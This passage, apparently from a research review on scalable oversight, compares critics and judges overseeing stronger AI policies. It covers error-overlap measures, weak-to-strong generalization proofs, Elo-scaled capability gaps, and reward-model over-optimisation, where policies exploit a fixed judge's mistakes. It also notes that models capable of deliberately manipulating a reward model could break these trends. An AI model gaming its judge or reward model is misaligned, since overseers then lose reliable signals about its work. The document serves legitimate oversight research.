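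Kenton and colleagues didn't match the sizes of the gaps, so their study doesn't show that the kind of gap matters when the size is the same. Judges without the article may have had more room to improve. All four judges did best when they read the article themselves, so debate was an imperfect substitute for the missing information.

Kenton and colleagues argue that experiments should ideally use gaps in several capabilities, because superhuman systems will probably differ from people in reasoning, creativity and knowledge, not only in what they have read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats this argument and reports the contrast between human and AI judges described in its title. The debater was the same throughout, so the difference came from the judges. A weak model may therefore be a poor stand-in for a person, although the people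 and the models may also have differed in accuracy before the debate.

### A skill gap with nothing hidden

A critic can help a less skilled judge even when the judge has all the information. In the five pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge saw the problem, the policy's answer and the arguments. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. They checked the answers by running tests on the programs and comparing the puzzle answers with hidden solutions.

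The last column gives the improvement, in points of macro-F1, over a version in which the policy argued for its answer without a critic. Macro-F1 averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

| Policy and critic | Judge | Task | Policy solves | Judge solves | Gain from critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
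| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The size of the solving gap doesn't predict the gain, as in the two pairs compared earlier. The critic added 14.0 points both when the judge was 8.5 percentage points behind and when it was 50 points behind, but added nothing when the judge was 13.2 points behind. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected right answers about as often as before. On the code problems, two advocates without a critic didn't help as much, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

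The policy and the critic in this experiment are always the same model, so only the two gaps that involve the judge vary. These two gaps are therefore equal on any general measure of strength, and differ only on the separate test of how well each model classifies answers. The results show that a judge can be well behind that model and still benefit, but the experiment doesn't test a critic that is weaker than its policy.

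When one model fills both roles, the critic is also likely to share the policy's mistakes. The critics' errors were mostly failures to catch wrong answers. Shared mistakes would produce this pattern, but so would a critic that tends to accept answers whichever model wrote them.

The same problem can affect judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a weaker judge to supervise a stronger policy in mathematics, but the two had similar architectures and training data. The paper warns that oversight may fail in different ways when people supervise a superhuman system.

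### Measuring error overlap

How often two models agree is a poor measure of how many mistakes they share, because accurate models agree often by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure called error consistency, which corrects for this. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the two accuracies, and let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Then

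$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 82%. If observed agreement is also 82%, $k$ is 0. If it is 94%, agreement is 12 points above chance out of a possible 18, so $k$ is 0.67.

Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. For oversight this is a serious flaw, because a critic that reaches a different wrong answer will still object to the policy's. Goel and colleagues' own measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), counts agreement only when the models choose the same option. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar. For questions with $m$ options,

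$$c_{\text{obs}} = \text{average of } \sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o), \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}.$$

Here $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities the models give to option $o$, and $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option. CAPA then combines the two quantities as $k$ does. Suppose two fully confident models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. They would choose the same option 65.3% of the time by chance. If they do so 80% of the time, their CAPA is 0.42.

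*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This rate was higher for models from the same developer, models with the same base architecture and more accurate models. The higher rate among accurate models may be partly harmless, since they may choose the same wrong option because it is nearly right.

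### Similar judges are more generous

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. They measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because the more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% to 41%).

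A judge that re-solves each problem would behave this way. In the re-solving model described earlier, $c$ is a form of error overlap, and of two judges with the same solving accuracy, the one with the higher $c$ accepts more wrong answers.

Jack Lu, Ryan Teehan, Jinran Jin and Mengye Ren found a similar pattern among model families in *When Does Verification Pay Off*. They used 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how much a judge could improve a policy by filtering its answers:

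$$\text{gain} = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}] - \Pr[\text{correct}].$$

Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers. If the judge also accepts 30% of its wrong answers, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 60% of the wrong answers, the gain is only 9 points.

Gains were largest when the judge and the model it judged came from different families, smaller when they came from the same family, and smallest when a model judged itself. Better solvers accepted more of the wrong answers that came from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Judges also accepted more wrong answers from models whose written solutions resembled their own.

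Bias may be one reason self-judging gives poor results. Another may be that the model has already caught the errors it can catch while writing its solution. Qwen3 models checked their own work in 96% of their solutions before anyone asked them to, and the DeepSeek models did so in 73%.

### Why another family may not help much

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a much smaller benefit from mixing families. They had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, so neither model in a pair was marking the other's work. If the two models wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability

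$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that two unrelated models would have, and it depends only on how often each is wrong. Lowering the correlation reduces only the second term.

Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, choosing a model from another family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

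Under this formula, the benefit can easily disappear. Two models that each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, share errors on 9.8% of those claims. Replacing one of them with a model that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 25% of false claims instead of 20%, the figure is 9.5%.

These findings are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues. A judge reading a policy's solution may be swayed by reasoning that resembles its own, and this can't happen when two models assess a bare claim. Family is also a crude label, since Lu and colleagues, for example, count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families.

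Among the best models, choosing a critic from a different company may not prevent shared mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Pairs of one frontier model and one much weaker open model had an average correlation of only 0.07. A weaker critic may therefore have an advantage that no measure of strength captures, because it is less likely to share the policy's mistakes.

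### When disagreement guarantees an improvement

Difference also seems to help when a weak model supplies training labels, as in the experiments of Burns and colleagues. Goel and colleagues repeated that design with 12 pairs of open models on 15 tasks. Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors before training (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85). The correlation fell to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models, so the size of the gap explained much of the relationship, but not all of it.

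The "weak" supervisors in this experiment had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the "strong" students had 7 to 9 billion. But the supervisors had already trained on the tasks, and on average they were 4.1 points more accurate than the students were at the start. After training, the students were 3.3 points ahead of their supervisors.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a theorem that helps to explain such gains. Let $t$ be the true values, $w$ the weak supervisor's predictions and $s$ the student's predictions after training on them. Under certain conditions,

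$$\mathbb{E}[(s-t)^2] \le \mathbb{E}[(w-t)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(s-w)^2].$$

The student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the amount of their disagreement. The theorem requires the following:

- The task is to predict numbers, and squared error measures the mistakes.
- The student chooses from a convex set of functions, meaning that any weighted average of two allowed functions is also allowed. This holds if training adjusts only a final linear layer.
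- The set contains the true function.
- The student finds the function in the set that fits the supervisor's predictions best.

In a small example, two items each have a true value of 10, and the supervisor predicts 8 for one and 14 for the other. The student always predicts the same number for both items, which matches the truth, but it must learn that number from the supervisor's predictions. Its best fit is their average, 11. The supervisor's average squared error is 10, the student's is 1, and the average squared difference between their predictions is 9. The student is more accurate than the supervisor because it could not copy the inconsistency between the supervisor's two predictions.

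The proof treats each set of predictions as a point, with squared error as the squared distance between points. Training moves the student to the point closest to the supervisor in the set of points the student can reach. That set is convex and contains the truth, so the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

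The inequality does not include the size of the gap in strength between supervisor and student. If two supervisors have the same error, the theorem guarantees a larger gain from the one the trained student disagrees with more. Strength enters the theorem only through the assumption that the student can represent the truth.

Charikar and colleagues also showed what happens when that assumption is badly wrong. They normally used a two-layer neural network to supervise an eight-layer one. When they swapped the two, the disagreement matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The same reversal happened without a swap when both networks had little pretraining data, because the smaller one then learned more useful features. The researchers conclude that "weak" and "strong" should depend on the quality of what a network has learned and not only on how complex a function it can express.

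Two papers in 2025 extended the theorem beyond squared error. One of them, *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025), covers classification, but only with an unusual training objective. The objective measures disagreement between the student and supervisor with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and depends on the order in which they are compared. Here the order is the opposite of the one used in ordinary training. The paper also relaxes the convexity condition by combining many student models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

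*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for KL divergence and also limits how much the student can improve on its supervisor. Their errors can differ by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between them. Training reduces that disagreement, so a student that learns to imitate its supervisor too closely can't improve on it much. In the paper's experiments, longer training on the supervisor's labels made the students less accurate, and GPT-2-XL eventually did worse than its much smaller supervisor.

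The theorem doesn't apply directly to critics. In the theorem, the student tries to agree with the supervisor, and any remaining disagreement comes from what the student can't copy. A critic's disagreement can have any cause. A critic that rejects every answer disagrees with the policy as much as possible, but its verdicts carry no information. The theorem also has no judge who must choose between two conflicting views.

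### Knowing who is right

A critic's disagreement is useful only if the judge can work out which side is right. Hossain and colleagues' results show how much this matters. The table gives estimates of how often a second model would disagree with a frontier model that is right about 92 of 100 comparisons. The estimates use the formula for shared errors and the study's average accuracies and correlations.

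| Second model | Accuracy | Disagrees when the first is wrong | Disagrees when the first is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model | 92% | 3.2 of 8 | 3.2 of 92 |
| A weaker open model | 66% | 4.4 of 8 | 30.4 of 92 |

The weaker model finds more of the errors, but seven in eight of its objections are false alarms. A judge would do better with the weaker model if they can check every objection, and otherwise with the second frontier model, whose objections are right half the time.

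Majority votes in the study also gave mixed results. On the first dataset, the three frontier models together were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a more varied group of eleven models that included five weaker ones. On a second dataset, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the varied group was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the frontier models.

### Measuring overlap without an answer key

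Measuring error overlap usually requires knowing the right answers, but so does measuring solving accuracy or the share of errors a critic finds. Researchers can also detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false.

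After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that on three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in the median pair accepted were false. Without labels, the check could confirm that at least 2% to 11% were false. It misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the models' verdicts alone can't reveal these cases without further assumptions. The check also needs claims with clear opposites, which an essay or a long program may not provide.

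### Separating size, kind and overlap

None of these studies varies the kind of gap and the error overlap while holding the size of the gap fixed. An experiment that did so would need one policy, two critics and two judges. One judge would be a capable model without a key document, and the other would be a less capable model that has it. The researchers would choose questions on which both judges had the same accuracy without help.

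The two critics should be equally accurate but differ in how many mistakes they share with the policy. The researchers would have to match the critics' accuracy on answers from other models, because matching it on the policy's own answers would remove much of the expected effect of the shared mistakes. Both critics would need the document so that either could quote from it. Testing each critic with each of the two judges would give four combinations.

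If only the size of the gap matters, the judges' verdicts should improve by about the same amount in all four cases. If the kind of gap matters, the judge without the document should gain more than the less capable one, whichever critic it has. If overlap matters, both judges should do better with the critic that shares fewer of the policy's mistakes. If only the more capable judge does better with that critic, that would suggest that low overlap helps only a judge that can check the critic's objections.

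One pair of critics wouldn't be enough, because two models with different mistakes usually differ in other ways, such as how clearly they write. Researchers could reduce this problem by training several copies of one model on different data and keeping those that are equally accurate. Goel and colleagues note that making a model less similar to another without harming its abilities is an open problem, so finding suitable critics may be the hardest part of the experiment.

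## Does the same gap mean the same thing at other levels and over time?

People will eventually need to oversee models stronger than any in today's experiments. To extrapolate from those experiments, researchers have to assume that a gap of a given size makes oversight equally hard at every level. If a critic can oversee a policy that scores 15 points above it, a better critic should also be able to oversee a policy that scores 15 points above its own score. Whether this is plausible depends heavily on the units used to measure the gap. The gap can also change within a single training run, because the policy keeps learning while the critic may stay the same.

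### What one percentage point is worth

The Elo formula links win rates to differences in rating. If we treat a test as an opponent and each right answer as a win, the same formula turns an accuracy $p$ into a rating relative to the test:

$$\text{rating} = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of a right answer. A model that improves from 50% to 51% raises its odds from 1 to 1.04, a gain of about 7 Elo points. A model that improves from 98% to 99% raises its odds from 49 to 99, a gain of about 122 Elo points.

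The hypothetical critic and policy from earlier solved 65% and 80% of their mathematics problems, which put them 133 Elo points apart. If they improved to 80% and 95%, the gap would still be 15 percentage points, but it would grow to 271 Elo points.

Training compute gives a similar picture. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, assume that an answer is right only if all $T$ of its tokens are right, and that errors on different tokens are independent. With training compute $C$ and constants $A$ and $\alpha$, this gives

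$$\text{accuracy} = e^{-TAC^{-\alpha}}.$$

By one estimate, raising a model's accuracy from 98% to 99%, which halves its error rate, takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. By the same formula, going from 50% to 51% takes only about a fifth more.

Neither conversion is exact. The Elo version assumes that all the questions are equally difficult, which isn't true of any real test. It also magnifies noise near the top of the scale. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 11 Elo points for a model that scores 50% and 39 for one that scores 98%. At scores that high, a few mistakes in the answer key could look like a large difference in ability.

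We can compare differences on a scale only if equal differences mean the same thing everywhere on it. This is true of Elo for win rates, because a 100-point lead predicts a 64% win rate whether the players are weak or strong. It is also true of the logarithms of training compute and time horizon, because an equal step always multiplies the compute or the task length by the same factor. It is not true of raw accuracy under either of the conversions above.

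A scale that passes the test isn't necessarily suitable for oversight. A 100-point lead on Chatbot Arena predicts the same share of votes at every level, but a critic with that lead could catch a different share of errors at different levels. In the games of Engels and colleagues, for example, overseers' performance improved with general ability at a different rate from that of the models they oversaw, so the same Elo gap could produce different results at different levels.

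Fogelson and colleagues point out that researchers often choose a metric because it ranks models correctly, which it can do even if the distances between its scores mean nothing. Such distances have misled people before. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reported in 2023 that some abilities no longer seemed to appear suddenly in large models when Schaeffer and colleagues used metrics that penalised small models less.

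Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-token answer only if every token is right. A model that improves from 50% to 60% accuracy on each token raises its test score from 0.1% to 0.6%. One that improves from 80% to 90% raises its score from 11% to 35%. The second model seems to have improved much more, although both gained ten percentage points per token.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

Whether a gap appears to close over time can also depend on the metric. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two developers who start with the same training compute. One spends the same amount on every new model, while the other increases its spending exponentially. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms help both, so the fixed-budget models keep improving, but the frontier models' effective compute grows faster.

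They prove two results for any metric that rises smoothly with compute and never falls:

- If the metric has an upper limit, as accuracy does, the gap eventually shrinks to zero. Both models approach the same limit, and the frontier model gets there first.
- If the metric has no upper limit, the gap vanishes only when performance grows more slowly than $\log\log C$. At exactly that rate it settles at a constant, and at any faster rate it widens forever. (This result also requires the growth to be fairly regular.)

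A gap on a bounded metric usually widens before it narrows. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) found this for loss in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. With their main estimates, the gap peaks a little over three years after the two compute budgets separate. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, it peaks after about ten years. So a few years of widening don't show that a gap will keep widening.

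Fogelson and colleagues derive a bounded metric, success on one-hour tasks, and an unbounded one, the time horizon, from a single trend that starts with the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The table gives values calculated from their formulas.

| Years after start | One-hour tasks: small budget | One-hour tasks: frontier | Time horizon: small budget | Time horizon: frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
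| 0 | 12% | 12% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 29% | 51% | 22 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| 4 | 56% | 89% | 1.3 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 | 92% | 99.8% | 18 hours | 1,325 hours |

On one-hour tasks, the gap grows from 22 points after two years to 33 after four, then falls to 7 after eight. The gap in time horizon keeps growing, from 42 minutes to 10 hours and then to about 1,300 hours. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They use METR's older estimate that horizons double every seven months, but its November 2026 estimate was about 3.6 months. With a faster trend, the same pattern would appear sooner.

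Which gap matters depends on how people use the models. An engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours mostly cares how often the agent succeeds in that time. Another may want to hand over the longest job the agent can do reliably, and for that purpose the frontier model's lead keeps growing.

Fogelson and colleagues don't discuss critics, so what follows is an inference from their result. Suppose the small-budget model criticises the frontier model. Between the fourth and eighth years, the critic would narrow the gap on a test made of one-hour tasks. But by then people would probably be giving the frontier model much longer tasks. On tasks that the frontier model completes half the time, the critic would succeed 28% of the time after two years, 14% after four and 2% after eight.

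These numbers show why a shrinking gap on a fixed test is weak evidence that oversight is getting easier. Oversight could still work, though, because a critic may find an error in work it couldn't have done itself.

The inference also assumes a fixed critic budget. If a developer instead gave every critic a tenth of its policy's training compute, the gap would stay constant on any metric that grows in proportion to $\log C$.

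### Training against a fixed judge

A gap can also change within a single training run. Researchers may measure it before training starts, but the policy then learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge doesn't change, its accuracy on the policy's early answers may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on later ones.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect with GPT-3 models, which are now very old, using reward models as judges. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers in place of people. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one. The gold score rose at first, then fell even as the policy continued to optimise the small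 model's score, a pattern called over-optimisation.

One of their methods, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the original policy's answers and the selected ones, so that a larger $d$ means more optimisation. The gold score, measured from the policy's starting point, followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

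The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces them. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the peak score is 1.00, which the policy reaches by choosing the best of about 150 answers. If a better reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.20, the peak score rises to 1.25, and the policy reaches it by choosing the best of about 1,400.

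Larger reward models gave better gold scores, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as they grew. Policy size mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using a 12-million-parameter reward model for both. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same $d$. The difference between the gold score and the small reward model's score was also nearly the same. Over-optimisation was therefore not noticeably worse when the policy was 500 times the reward model's size than when it was 100 times. This is a problem for defining the gap between two models by their relative size, although two policies are too few to establish a trend.

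*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), a newer study with more policy sizes, found a different pattern. During training, each Qwen3 policy wrote two stories per prompt, and a judge chose the better one. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, trained on Reddit votes, rated the policy's progress. When the judge had 4 billion parameters and reasoned before each verdict, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended, after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130.

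These results may be consistent with the earlier ones, because Gao and colleagues compared policies that had changed by the same amount, whereas Raychev and colleagues compared them after the same number of steps. The early peak also didn't appear with a judge of the same size that gave its verdict without reasoning. With that judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked late in training, at step 450.

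The judges' accuracy before policy training poorly predicted how useful they would be. Judges that reasoned first agreed more often with the 32-billion-parameter model about stories written by people, but judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Among versions of one reasoning judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

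"Better" here means better according to the 32-billion-parameter model, which also answered without reasoning and may have been biased towards policies trained by similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare the stories, it chose those from the immediate-answer runs in only 42 of 80 cases. In one of those runs, when the policy was rated highest, 94% of its stories began with the same line.

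The amount of training data sets another limit on optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that if a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point, the greatest possible improvement is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so it raises this limit by only about 41%. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

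The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The proof assumes the comparisons are the only source of information about which answers are good, though a pretrained model already has some of that information. Still, two reward models of the same size can support very different amounts of optimisation if one was trained on far more data.

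Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preferences. The policies' win rates rose and then fell, and the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning also described this pattern. Smaller policies relied more on simple features such as length.

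### Keeping the judge up to date

Developers can retrain the judge as the policy changes. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting a given amount of optimisation into $k$ rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. This assumes that their constants stay the same from round to round. Going from one round to two would then add as much as going from two to four.

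Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of retraining with small models. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled new answers from the latest policy. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Keeping the data from every round worked better than using only the latest data.

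Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version were hard to repair, even with a better reward model. Measuring the gap again after each round may therefore reveal a problem too late to fix it without starting over.

Judges can also go out of date when developers release new models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three judges on answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. The answers came from an older group of models that solved 17–26% of the problems and a newer group that solved 42–50%. Each judge saw a right and a wrong answer from the same model and, as in *JudgeBench*, had to pick the right one whichever came first. The table shows results for one of three training methods, on problems the judges had not trained on.

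| Judge | Trained on old answers, tested on old | Trained on old answers, tested on new | Trained on new answers, tested on new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

All three judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers. Across the three training methods, accuracy dropped by 0.9 to 6.2 points, and training on new answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where the drops were at most 1.8 points and the gains at most 4.4.

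Outdated training explains only part of the drop. Before this training, the same three judges already scored 3.0, 4.7 and 2.7 points lower on the new answers than on the old ones. The new answers were probably harder to judge, which fits the earlier finding that stronger models make errors harder to detect. With the training method in the table, only Mistral 24B had a clearly larger drop after training than before.

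A judge trained on new answers was at most 3.3 points less accurate on old answers than a judge trained on old answers, and in some cases it was more accurate.

Giving the old judge some extra training on new answers takes less compute than training a judge from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this with one of their methods. The extra training raised accuracy on new answers by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points for the three judges, whereas training from scratch raised it by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. These figures, from their own table, don't support their claim that the extra training removed most of the advantage of training from scratch. The extra training was much shorter, so more of it might have helped.

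Unfamiliar questions could be a bigger problem than unfamiliar answers. The version of Mistral 24B trained on new answers scored 81.3% on new answers to questions from its training set, but 71.1% on questions it hadn't seen. Measuring the judge only on familiar questions would overestimate its performance, even if the policy hadn't changed.

### When a single gap may be enough

Researchers can still use a single gap over a narrow range, because a smooth curve is almost straight over a short stretch. Between 40% and 60% accuracy, one percentage point equals about 7 Elo points, so the choice between the two scales hardly matters. Researchers can also stay within one model family and one task, which avoids the opposite trends that Burns and colleagues found on chess and language questions.

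There is some evidence that simple measures work well in these conditions. Across 16 of Raychev and colleagues' training set-ups, policy size, judge size and type of judge explained 95% of the variation in ratings. For judges that answered immediately, doubling the policy's size was associated with a gain of 176 Elo points, and doubling the judge's size with a gain of 136. The ratio of the two sizes would not have been enough to describe the ratings, because doubling both models leaves the ratio unchanged but was associated with a gain of 312 points. However, the ratings measured the quality of the stories, which a larger policy would probably improve anyway. The researchers also didn't test the fit on new set-ups.

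Refitting the curve whenever the models change would also help, much as retraining helped the judges. But each refit needs new answers with reliable labels, and those labels are hard to get once the policy does work that experts can't check.

The best way to settle the question is to fit a curve to weaker pairs of models and test it on stronger pairs that played no part in the fit. Let $g$ be the overseer's ability, $\Delta$ the policy's lead, and $q$ the share of cases in which oversight succeeds. Researchers could fit

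$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\Delta + cg$$

to the weaker pairs and publish their predictions before testing the stronger ones. They should include pairs with the same gap at different levels of ability. If equal gaps are equally hard to bridge, $c$ should be close to zero, and a version without the last term should predict the stronger pairs just as well. Repeating the exercise with compute, Elo, solving accuracy and skill at finding errors would show which measure extrapolates best.

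Such a test could follow the example of Gao and colleagues, who chose their best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then checked it with up to 60,000. They increased the amount of optimisation but kept the same models, whereas a test of the capability gap would have to extend to stronger models. It should also measure oversight at several points during training with the critic held fixed, since a curve fitted only to untrained policies could miss the effects of over-optimisation.

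A successful test would justify extrapolating a little further, but not indefinitely. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, which theirs were not. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the test with each new generation of policies, while they can still check the answers.
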